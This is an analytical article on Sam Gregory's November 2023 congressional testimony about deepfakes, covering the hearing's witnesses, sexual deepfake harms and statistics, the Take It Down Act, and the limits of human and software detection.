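# Sam Gregory's November 2023 testimony to Congress on deepfakes

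## The hearing of 8 November 2023 and its four witnesses

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 November 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on how the technology was advancing and what Congress might do about its misuse. One of the four witnesses was Sam Gregory, then executive director of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use photos and video to document abuses. He asked Congress for a federal law on sexual deepfakes, ways to show how a piece of media was made, and better detection tools for the people who most need them. He made this case in about five minutes of spoken testimony and in a 17-page written statement, *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS* (2023).

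The hearing was first scheduled for 24 October. The notice for that date, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), lists Gregory, the computer scientist David Doermann, and Dana Rao, general counsel and chief trust officer of the software company Adobe. The committee postponed the session. When the subcommittee met on 8 November, Rao was no longer on the panel, and Gregory and Doermann were joined by Mounir Ibrahim of the technology company Truepic and the law professor Spencer Overton. The hearing ran from 3:41 to 4:43 p.m., according to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, was the only Democrat among the six members present. He began by complaining that the subcommittee had dropped its regular hearing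 on how federal agencies manage their computer systems.

Mace and Connolly both raised a New Jersey case in which high school students had used AI to make pornographic images of female classmates. Connolly spoke of a dozen victims; Townhall's *Deepfake Technology Is Now 'One of the Greatest Challenges We Face'* (2023) reported at least 30. Mace also cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 54 states and territories urged Congress to act on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Connolly praised the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued the week before, which told the Commerce Department to develop standards for detecting fake content and tracing the origins of authentic content. The committee had first scheduled the hearing for six days before Biden issued the order, so the order cannot have prompted it. The American press reports on New Jersey that Gregory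 cites also came after that first date, in early November. The delay therefore allowed members to discuss both the case and the order.

### The witnesses

Gregory had worked at WITNESS since 2000 but had run it for less than a year. Its work on deepfakes went back to a meeting of experts in June 2018, held with First Draft, a group that studied misinformation. WITNESS (2018) published a report of the meeting in July, which included a chapter on the "arms race" between making fakes and exposing them. The programme that followed was called "Prepare, Don't Panic", and WITNESS (2018) wrote in a blog post that one of its purposes was to "push back against apocalyptic narratives". After five years of urging people not to panic, Gregory told the subcommittee that others had often overhyped deepfakes, but that recent shifts in the technology now called for a fuller response.

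He had also made some of the same arguments to the Senate eight weeks earlier. He acknowledges in a footnote to his House statement that its section on disclosure (telling viewers or machines that AI was used) draws on his testimony of 12 September 2023 to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, also titled *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS* (2023). His Senate summary offered five options, on consultation, transparency, personal data, privacy law and detection. It did not include a law on sexual deepfakes, which he put first in the House. Gregory left the executive directorship on 28 August 2026, the date WITNESS had announced, and Tech Policy Press' contributor biography, *Sam Gregory*, now lists him as a visiting scholar at American University.

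Ibrahim spoke first. His company, Truepic, sells software that records when, where and how a phone took a picture, and seals that record into the file. Information about how a piece of media was made, edited and distributed is called provenance. Truepic belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for attaching signed provenance records, called Content Credentials, to media files. Ibrahim wanted the standard to be more widely used. He suggested that government use it for its own communications, and he cited existing legislation and the executive order as signs of progress.

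Ibrahim's reasons were not only commercial. As a young diplomat in Damascus at the start of the Arab Spring, he had watched protesters risk beatings to film the violence with their phones. Later, at the United Nations, he saw governments dismiss such footage as fake. The advantage a person gets by dismissing a genuine recording is called the liar's dividend. He conceded that there was "no silver bullet". The House Oversight Committee's press release, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), also quotes him as saying that 90% of new online content would be wholly or partly synthetic within one to two years, a figure he credited only to "some estimates". He did not say this aloud, so it presumably comes from his written statement.

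Doermann, of the State University of New York at Buffalo, was the most pessimistic witness about the technical fight against deepfakes, and the best qualified to judge it. At DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, he had started MediFor, a programme to detect manipulated images at scale, and overseen $150 million of research funding. He had already warned Congress about deepfakes in 2019 (Nealon, 2023, *UB AI expert Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes*). He now told members that detection, or judging after the fact whether AI had made or altered something, could no longer solve the problem, even if whatever it caught was removed. In his written testimony, he called the effort to prevent harm "a race we will likely never win" (*Statement for the Record*, 2023). He proposed media literacy in schools, stronger privacy and consent laws, more research, and a system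 for technology companies to share what they learn about fakes, as they already did with cyberattacks.

Overton, of George Washington University, was the minority witness, invited by the Democrats. In *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023) he argued that deepfakes do the most harm to women, communities of colour and religious minorities, and that detection tools work less well for people of colour. One of his examples was a video, made by students in Putnam County, New York, in which a school principal appeared to rant about Black pupils and threaten to bring a machine gun to school. In a weaker example, he told the subcommittee that a deepfake of a Chicago mayoral candidate, Paul Vallas, had gone viral just before the election, "and that candidate lost". Overton gave no evidence that the clip affected the result. Vallas led the first round in February 2023, held after the clip spread, but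 lost the run-off in April.

The four witnesses agreed on a good deal, but their agreement counts for somewhat less than four independent opinions would. WITNESS, like Truepic, was a member of the C2PA, and Gregory disclosed in his statement that WITNESS had co-chaired the coalition's taskforce on threats and harms. Overton cited an article that Gregory had co-written. Unlike Ibrahim, Gregory had joined the coalition to press human rights concerns on it, and he spent much of his time on how provenance could go wrong.

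### What the technology could do

Gregory used "deepfake technologies" broadly, for AI tools that create or manipulate images, video or audio. Many people in 2023 still meant something narrower, a video with one person's face on another's body. The difference matters for the figures that members and witnesses quoted. Connolly cited a study that put non-consensual pornography at 96% of deepfake videos; Gregory wrote that the vast majority of synthetic media serves productivity, creativity or communication "without malice". Both can be true, because the study concerned deepfake videos online and Gregory had in mind everything that comes out of an image generator or a voice tool. (Mace's statement that more than 90% of deepfake *images* are pornographic is probably a slip for videos.)

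The early face swaps came mostly from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. By 2023 many image tools used diffusion models instead, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to form a picture that fits the request. Gregory noted that these models follow a user's wishes more flexibly, but he spent most of his account on what had changed for users. Image generation had moved from niche apps into Google Search, Microsoft Bing and Adobe Firefly. Users could describe what they wanted in a sentence of plain language, without code or special hardware. Tools such as Midjourney could also produce variations of a picture on request, so making many images took almost no extra effort.

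His list of what had become widely available in November 2023 was already long:

- cloning a voice from a short recording
- generating an image from a written prompt
- creating a synthetic avatar, or a simple animated video from a single photo
- putting a plausible naked body in place of a clothed one
- swapping faces with a celebrity in an app.

Live deepfakes were also feasible, and Gregory mentioned attacks in which fraudsters feed fake video into systems that check identity by face. But he said most people still could not recreate a complex scene in realistic video or produce a truly convincing face swap, because both took money, computing power and skill in post-production and visual effects.

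Gregory was not quite consistent about how much audio voice cloning requires. In his written statement, he first describes cloning from "a few seconds" of audio as already widely available, but a page later he writes that it takes a minute and that research promises to reduce this to a few seconds in the future. In his spoken testimony, he said a minute. The safer reading is that a minute was enough for ordinary tools in 2023 and that laboratories were doing better.

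He then gave the subcommittee four forecasts. The tools would become easier to instruct in plain language, users would be able to tailor the results more closely, the results would look and sound more realistic, and video would "eventually" make advances like those in audio and images. In writing, he added that the tools would need less source material, that cloned voices would carry emotion and the acoustics of a room, and that language models would help tailor synthetic content to each recipient, even interactively. The first three forecasts extend trends he had just described and seem almost certain to have come true. The one about video is more informative, since video was where he had drawn the line between what anyone could do and what only specialists could.

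Within two years, someone with a phone and no training could make the kind of realistic video scene that Gregory had said required a budget. In February 2024, three months after the hearing, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, previewed a video generator named Sora, whose realistic scenes VentureBeat later said "wowed the world". By the time the company released a version ten months later, many competitors were already offering their own. A Sora app followed in September 2025 and drew a million downloads in five days, according to MaltaToday's *OpenAI pulls Sora video app over deepfake concerns*. Its users could scan their faces, generate realistic videos of themselves and let other people use the likeness, iAfrica reported. The misuse Gregory feared also appeared. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures, among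 them Martin Luther King Jr., only after protests from family estates and an actors' union.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. MaltaToday attributed the closure to worries about deepfakes, but a company spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* cited the demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research. Under either explanation, the closure does not count against Gregory's forecast, because OpenAI withdrew one product from a field that other companies had entered by 2024. Gregory was right about the direction but gave no date, and a legislator who heard "eventually" might reasonably have expected more time.

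### What he asked for, and what people heard

Gregory first asked for federal legislation on existing harms, above all non-consensual sexual deepfakes, but also AI-generated CSAM. Second, he asked for ways to add provenance to AI-made content and show it to viewers. Makers of ordinary human-made content could choose whether to take part. He said these systems should show how a piece of media was made, but not who made it. Third, he asked for federal research and investment in detection, and for closing what he called the detection equity gap, meaning that journalists, human rights defenders and election officials lacked the tools and skills they needed more than anyone.

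These requests reflected Gregory's call for a "pipeline of responsibility" that runs from the companies that build the underlying models, through those that turn them into apps, to the platforms that distribute the results. In his written statement, he also asked Congress to consider a comprehensive data privacy law, a request he left out of his spoken testimony. He said only in the spoken testimony that provenance and detection, two of the measures he had requested, matter less for sexual deepfakes, because the victim suffers whether or not viewers know that the image is fake.

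The members did not press Gregory much on his testimony. Mace and Burchett questioned the whole panel, but only Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, addressed a question to Gregory alone, asking how to authenticate content without creating a surveillance state.

Reports of the hearing covered different parts of Gregory's testimony, and some did not mention him. The House Oversight Committee's press release the next day quoted him only on the growing number of sexual deepfakes, using words from his written statement, and drew on Ibrahim for provenance. It left out Overton and Connolly. Miller (2023), introducing a transcript for Tech Policy Press, highlighted Gregory's warning that governments or others could misuse provenance for surveillance and to stifle speech. Courthouse News covered the most of his argument, quoting him on harms, provenance and privacy. Townhall focused on Ibrahim and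 did not mention Gregory. FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation* did not mention him either, although it was about the research funding that he too had requested. None of these reports included his complaint that the people who most needed detection tools could not get them.

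## The harms Gregory described and his call for federal law

Gregory listed the harms of deepfakes together, but only some of them depend on deception. A cloned voice on the telephone does damage only if the listener believes it, while a fake nude of a schoolgirl harms her even when everyone who sees it knows that a classmate made it with an app. Gregory said that for sexual deepfakes "real versus fake is often beside the point", which is why he asked for a law on these images rather than better labels.

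### Harm that does not depend on deception

The New Jersey case supports him. At a second subcommittee hearing, in March 2024, Dorota Mani described what had happened to her daughter Francesca at Westfield High School. The House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024) records her testimony. Boys had made fake nudes of several girls. Nothing in Mani's account suggests that anyone took the images for real photographs, so a label reading "made with AI" would not have changed what followed. The school read out the girls' names over the intercom. When Francesca left the vice principal's office, she saw boys laughing at girls who were visibly upset. Mani said the only penalty was one day's suspension for one boy.

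The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research by an international group of experts, also concludes that identifying such an image as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. But in a survey described in Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, nearly a quarter of the teenagers who had come across AI sexual content thought fake nudes were less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Even so, 82% thought making one without permission should be illegal.

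AI-generated CSAM that shows a real child does the same kind of harm. Offenders also use fabricated pictures for blackmail. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a finding that 11% of financial sexual extortion reports with identifiable tactics involved threats with fabricated images of the child. The threat works even though the victim knows the picture is fake. Gregory also cited a news story in which Tom Hanks and others warned of deepfake advertisements. Such advertisements deceive customers, but they also take away an actor's control of his face, which a label would not prevent.

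Gregory was right to say "often", because some people still need to know whether an image is real. Police need to know whether a picture shows a child they could rescue, and John Shehan of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) told the second hearing that AI images make this harder. Gregory asked for tools to help investigators sort the material. But the person depicted mainly needs someone to remove the image and hold its maker responsible, and labels and detection software can't do either unless the law or a platform's rules require it.

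### How many sexual deepfakes there were

Gregory wrote that 2023 was on course to produce more sexual deepfake videos than all earlier years combined. His source was an analysis that a researcher had shared with the magazine WIRED. According to the summary in *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk* (Sjouwerman, 2023), users had uploaded 244,625 videos in seven years to some of the most popular sites that host them, including 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023. About 131,600 were therefore from earlier years. For the forecast to hold, users had to upload fewer than 19,000 more by the end of December, and they had been adding over 12,000 a month.

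The prediction had come true by 2 December, when Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that an independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, had counted more than 143,000 new videos that year, more than in every other year combined. A campaign group later put the total at over 276,000, according to Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform*. That is almost exactly the WIRED total plus Oh's extra 30,000 videos, so the three figures probably share a source or cover much the same sites, and they should not count as separate confirmations.

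Overton gave far lower figures in his written testimony, citing 21,019 deepfake pornography videos for 2023, up from 3,725 in 2022. The figures come from a report by Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) describes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. The website's analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites, and concluded that 98% of the videos were pornographic.

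These numbers are hard to reconcile even with one another, probably because the yearly figures cover only some of the sites. If 98% of 95,820 videos were pornographic and only 24,744 of those dated from 2022 and 2023, about 69,000 were older. But a similar count in 2019 found just 14,678 deepfakes of every kind, so more than 54,000 pornographic videos would have had to appear in little more than two years, before output fell to 3,725 in 2022. The yearly figures, like the WIRED count, show that output was rising, but they are poor evidence of how much there was.

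Connolly's 96% comes from the 2019 count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold protection against deepfakes, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019). The figure was four years old when he used it, and by the second hearing he had switched to the newer 98%. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* reports that the companies behind the two figures used a similar method. Both looked for forums and websites devoted to deepfakes and searched popular pornography sites, an approach that will find a high share of pornography.

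Gregory's figure left out a great deal, but he was more careful than the others to say that it excluded videos on social media, privately shared videos, and manipulated photographs. The Westfield pictures were still images that pupils passed among themselves, so none of these counts would have included them.

Surveys of possible victims avoid this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share may be higher, since some victims never find out. An earlier survey cited in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) found 14.1%, but it also asked about threats and about pictures altered by ordinary digital means.

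Counting uploads has since become less useful because of how the tools have spread. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of the more than 2,000 models it examined closely, 96% targeted women, some of them Instagram users with few followers. Anyone who downloads such a model can make as many pictures as they like on their own computer, where researchers won't count them.

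Gregory gave no figure for AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and cited only the concern of the state attorneys general. At the second hearing, Shehan said that NCMEC had received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, out of more than 36 million in total. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 67,000. Some of these reports involve no image, since Shehan's examples included users who had asked a chatbot how to abuse a child. But chatbot conversations cannot explain the whole increase, because in Britain the Internet Watch Foundation recorded a 380% rise in 2024 in reports that contained actionable AI-generated material.

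### Scams and political recordings

Gregory wrote that AI audio scams were "proliferating," but his evidence for this was thin. He cited a Washington Post story about people who thought relatives were calling for help, and a warning about faked family emergencies from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. These sources are good evidence that criminals were using cloned voices, but weak evidence of how often.

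Good totals for voice-clone scams are still scarce, partly because victims often cannot tell whether they heard a clone or a good mimic. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the FTC, but that figure covers every kind of impersonation. *Behind the Deepfake* cites a tenfold rise in deepfakes detected between 2022 and 2023, a figure from Sumsub, an identity-checking company with a commercial interest in the problem. According to Newsroom America, the FTC asked the public in September 2026 whether its impersonation rule should also address advertising practices that help such scams.

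Gregory's political examples were all audio recordings. In Sudan, an anonymous account had posted clips in the cloned voice of former president Omar al-Bashir. In Britain, a fake recording had Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, swearing at his staff. In Slovakia, a recording released days before the September 2023 election, which the liberal party Progressive Slovakia lost, appeared to catch the party's leader, Michal Šimečka, discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote.

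Nobody has established that the Slovak recording changed the election result, and Gregory claimed only that people had used such audio to deceive. Overton implied more with his Chicago example, on weaker evidence. His written testimony called the Vallas clip a "likely deepfake" that thousands of people had shared, but he dropped "likely" when he spoke. Showing that either fake changed votes would require knowing at least how many undecided voters came across it and believed it.

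Existing laws do, however, cover deception. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, made this argument at the second hearing, citing the robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire that January. A detection company had traced the voice to the software that made it, and Szabo said the authorities could rely on existing law because "fraud is fraud". Federal regulators did fine the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Even Szabo accepted that the law had gaps on sexual deepfakes.

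### What federal law did not cover

Mace identified the main gap. Since 2022 a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 6851, had allowed people to sue anyone who disclosed intimate images of them without consent, for damages of up to $150,000, but Congress had written it with real images in mind. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether a victim of a deepfake could still use it. Overton replied that there was an argument for this, but that the question was whether the argument was sound. He said that almost all states had laws against "revenge porn", but that these did not clearly cover fakes, and that only some states had passed laws on deepfakes.

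Federal law had long covered pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct, but Szabo told the second hearing that a prosecution for CSAM required a real photograph of abuse. The difficult cases were nude images in which the child is doing nothing sexual, and images of children who do not exist. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images of nonexistent children because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made with real children. When Tim Burchett asked in November 2023 whether AI-generated images of children, "real or not", should be illegal, all four witnesses agreed, and none mentioned that ruling.

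Gregory's proposals came mostly in two short answers to Mace. He wanted Congress to extend federal law to synthetic content that serves the same purpose as revenge porn, clarify individual liability, and let victims in other countries use the law. He also wanted search engines and platforms to take some responsibility. He said people could find examples by searching for a public figure's name and the word "deepfakes", while victims had to request the removal of each copy separately. In his written statement, he added that Congress should consult the groups most affected and protect satire.

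Gregory called for a federal law but did not say whether it should punish making an image or only sharing it, or what a prosecutor should have to prove about intent. Overton was more specific. He wanted criminal and civil penalties for both creators and distributors, without a heavy burden of proof on intent.

### Connolly's naked emperor

Connolly then gave a hypothetical example that shows why the drafting is difficult. A caricaturist uses AI to portray a politician as the emperor with no clothes, naked except for a crown, to make the point that he has no merit. Connolly did not think this was pornography. He cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 ruling that makes it hard for public officials to win libel cases, as a sign of how much they must put up with. Overton thought that putting the same politician into a plainly pornographic fake would cross a legal line, and added that sexual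 fakes of women in politics were a problem even as satire. Connolly agreed about the harm but did not think the matter was simple.

A ban on all fake nudes of real people would also prohibit satire that shows a real person as the naked emperor. If the ban exempted anything presented as satire, a harasser could escape it by calling his work a joke. At the second hearing, Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, proposed a narrower rule against intentionally distributing "sexually explicit, photorealistic" material that appears to show an identifiable person without consent. This rule would allow a drawing of the emperor, but it would allow a photorealistic image only if nakedness alone did not count as sexually explicit.

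Waldman saw no constitutional difficulty, because the law has long punished false and harmful expression that others take to be true, such as fraud and defamation. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Gregory's argument. If a sexual deepfake does harm even when nobody believes it, it is unlike fraud, and under Waldman's reasoning a harasser could avoid punishment by labeling it as fake. Overton observed that courts accept disclosure requirements more readily than restrictions, but disclosure is the least useful remedy for these victims.

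The comparison with real intimate images is stronger. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing those images because doing so invades privacy, even though the images deceive nobody. Waldman also said that the harm from fake images was virtually indistinguishable from that of real ones. This reasoning supports Gregory's request even if the fake images fool nobody.

### The Take It Down Act

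President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, eighteen months after Gregory testified. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-made. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a genuine image, that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. These requirements should protect a cartoonist who draws a ruler naked as satire.

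The removal rule took effect a year later and applies more broadly. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the rule covers sites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' content, and that each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088. The person making the request must identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, according to the National Law Review.

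Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this part of the law before it passed. It lacks the public-concern test that applies to prosecutions, gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal, and sets no specific penalty for a false request. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from suit, while one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a fine, so a cautious company will remove lawful pictures too. Trump added to these worries in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself.

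Supporters can reply that speed matters most. Connolly told the second hearing that fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had more than 47 million views on X in early 2024 before the platform removed them. A platform can restore a cartoon it took down by mistake, but nobody can make people at a school forget a picture they have seen. This is a good argument for the 48-hour deadline, but not against allowing an appeal afterwards. American copyright law already gives an appeal to people whose posts are taken down, and allowing one here would do little harm to genuine victims.

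Enforcement has begun cautiously. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. It also wrote to a dozen sites that offer to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC told the sites to comply at once but said its letter was not a formal finding of a violation. In September, the agency explained what to do when a platform misses the deadline in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

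The Act imposed the individual liability Gregory wanted and some of the duties he sought for platforms. It did less to address his complaint that victims must chase every copy, because they still have to send a request to each platform. Search engines probably fall outside the rule because their main business is not hosting users' posts, yet they lead people to tools for making abusive deepfakes. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism organisation, analysed 31 websites offering these tools. Simple searches on Google and Bing found the tools, and the sites drew a combined 21 million visits a month.

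### Civil claims and bans on the tools

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, much like the extension of 15 U.S.C. 6851 that Gregory and Mace had discussed. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not act. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, when it still needed a House vote. The NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. That would address Gregory's concern about actors, but neither chamber had voted on the bill as of January 2026.

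Other governments have targeted the tools themselves, which the Take It Down Act covers only when an operator also publishes the images. The European Commission announced that a European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Minnesota passed its own ban, and in July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a technology policy writer, thinks people should shun both the apps and their users, but he expects xAI to have the stronger argument because he considers the law far too broad.

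## Detecting deepfakes by eye and by software

Gregory told the subcommittee that it was unreasonable to expect people to spot realistic fakes. The usual advice in 2023 was to count the fingers in a picture, check whether a face blinked, or listen for slips in a voice. In his written statement, which the House Oversight Committee published, he called such flaws "temporary failings of a process". Developers fix bad hands in the next version of a generator, and people who have learned to count fingers may then trust a fake because its hands look right.

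### What people can see and hear

Gregory cited research on voices, faces and video. In *Warning*, a study of cloned speech, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Listeners without examples scored 73.8% and listeners with them 75.5% on AUROC, the chance that a random fake gets a more suspicious rating than a random genuine clip. Guessing scores 50%. Gregory did not mention that averaging many listeners' answers for each clip raised the score to about 95%. The recordings contained audible clues, but individual listeners missed many of them.

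On synthetic faces, Gregory cited Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. According to *Is this real?*, their participants did no better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. On face-swapped video, he cited Nils Köbis and colleagues. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that viewers correctly accept 60 to 75% of real videos and wrongly accept high-quality deepfakes at a similar rate.

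Some video experiments have found much higher accuracy, up to 89%. The quality of the fakes explains part of the variation. In one early study, people identified 71% of the poorer deepfakes but only 24% of the good ones. This supports Gregory, because poor fakes become rarer as the tools improve.

A more recent experiment, reported in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people could spot videos made with generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions, each with 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake. They caught 52.6% of the new AI videos, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made largely with older methods, and recognized 76% of the real videos as real. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 56 papers that put human accuracy near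 chance.

Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% "near chance", which is a little harsh. Someone guessing blindly would call real and fake clips fake equally often. These viewers called 24% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes fake, so they could partly tell them apart. But for one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a starting image, they called only 25% of the clips fake, almost the same rate as for real clips. Sound and context would help viewers outside the laboratory, though most are not students at technical universities, as these viewers were. Gregory had written that people would "soon" be unable to spot many deepfakes. For short clips of a person speaking, that was largely true by 2026.

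### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar fakes

LTX 2.3 clips were among the easier ones for software, which does not depend on what people can see. Developers usually build a detector by giving a program thousands of examples labeled real or fake, and the program adjusts itself until it can separate them. It may learn any difference between the two groups, not necessarily what makes a video fake. In a face swap, that difference may be the seam where the new face meets the old head, but a generator that creates the whole scene leaves no such seam. Compression and resizing can also erase the traces a detector relies on.

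In the speech study, the detectors' accuracy fell from 100% on the kind of material they were trained on to 25% on other material, far worse than guessing, because they often mistook genuine voices for fakes. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts of this kind.

Gregory wrote that detection at scale and in real-world conditions was unlikely to exceed 85–90% accuracy, even with several techniques combined. When Burlison asked whether software could identify a deepfake, Doermann answered "85 percent maybe". Measured accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the test includes. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) gives 94.46% as the strongest published result on a collection that merges eight public benchmarks. This result is weak evidence against either man's estimate, because the developers of that detector had tuned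 it on the same data they used to evaluate it.

The best evidence on commercial tools comes from Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They tested 22 commercial models, whose makers had not seen the material. The highest accuracy was 78% on videos, 82% on images and 89% on audio. Freely available research models did far worse, with AUROC scores about half those they had achieved on older tests.

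Only the audio result falls within Gregory's range, and it probably overstates the detectors' accuracy, because the team had used commercial audio detectors to help decide some of the correct answers. However, users often submitted items because they could not judge them unaided, so the collection is harder to judge than typical uploads. The tools also had weaknesses that a forger could exploit easily. In the research models that Chandra and colleagues retrained on this material, background music lowered audio accuracy by 18%, mainly because the models missed more fakes.

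Results on the newest video are even worse. Shykula and colleagues ran nine research detectors on their 2026 clips, and the best scored 69.7%. Another scored 49.8%, down from 94.3% on older fakes. The detectors were all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and the test included no commercial products, so it mainly measures how poorly detectors trained on old fakes work on new ones.

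Retraining can improve a detector a great deal, but developers cannot easily tell in advance which examples will help. After the team retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator, it scored at least 93% on fakes from three commercial generators it had not been trained on. But it stayed at about 70% on a fourth, Kling 3.0, and retraining on clips from other generators either lowered its average or left it almost unchanged.

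Doermann said that whenever researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to cover up the evidence it looks for. Less effort may be enough, since *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that real-world results have been markedly lower than vendors' claims. Gregory's ceiling was about right for the best audio tools but too high for video.

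### The problem of scale

Doermann's more important objection, which he makes to Burlison in the House Oversight Committee's transcript, is that even an algorithm that is right 99.9% of the time would raise an almost prohibitive number of false alarms on a major platform.

If users upload one billion items and one in 10,000 is a deepfake (both numbers are illustrative), there are 100,000 fakes and 999.9 million genuine items. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds catches 99,900 fakes but also flags 999,900 genuine items, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. The table also includes a detector that is right 85% of the time, both on this platform and in a newsroom that checks 200 suspicious clips, half of them fake.

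| Setting | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, 99.9% accurate | 99,900 | 999,900 | 9% |
| Platform, 85% accurate | 85,000 | 149,985,000 | 0.06% |
| Newsroom, 85% accurate | 85 | 15 | 85% |

The same software is fairly helpful in a newsroom, where journalists have already picked out clips that are likely to be fake, but useless for automatic removal on a platform. A platform could set its detector to flag fewer clips, but it would miss more fakes. Alternatively, it could pay people to review a million flags. Doermann doubted that platforms would make the effort, since clicks sell advertising and the law did not hold them responsible.

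### Uneven errors

Detectors may also raise false alarms more often for some groups of people than for others. In the written testimony posted by the House Oversight Committee, Overton cited a difference in error rates of up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. The figure comes from *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021), which tested three detectors on sets of faces balanced by race and gender.

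The 10.7-point gap Overton cited does not support his claim that detectors work less well for people of colour. The detector with that gap had its highest error rate, 31.3%, on white women and its lowest, 20.6%, on African women. When Trinh and Liu trained the detectors on artificially blended pictures, the detectors did do worst on African faces, but error rates for African men, the group Overton singled out, were only 3.5 to 6.7 points higher than for the best group.

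He cited stronger evidence in the same passage, a finding that the detectors were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to call a real face fake if it belonged to an Asian or African woman rather than a white man. Trinh and Liu trace the bias partly to the training data, in which most people were white and face swaps between people of different races often looked irregular. Chandra and colleagues later found no significant difference by skin colour among image detectors, but those detectors made so many mistakes that a difference would have been hard to see. Neither study shows how a particular commercial product treats different groups.

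### The liar's dividend

A false alarm is especially useful to someone who wants a genuine recording to look fake. In 2023 an Indian politician said that scandalous audio clips of him were AI deepfakes, and the news site Rest of World had experts test them. Gregory cited the case as an example of people dismissing real content as AI, so he evidently thought the clips were at least partly genuine. If they were, the politician was trying to benefit from the liar's dividend. He only had to make it seem possible that someone had faked his voice, and voice cloning had already made that possible by 2023.

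The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", warned that this dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Overton quoted the passage in a footnote, but nobody at the hearing discussed how the warning applied to Doermann's proposal to teach media literacy in schools. Lessons that only warn pupils about fakes could make real evidence easier to deny.

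The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Their results suggest that politicians can win more support by falsely calling a story about a scandal misinformation than by staying silent or apologizing. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but did little against video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available, so the tactic may now work better against video.

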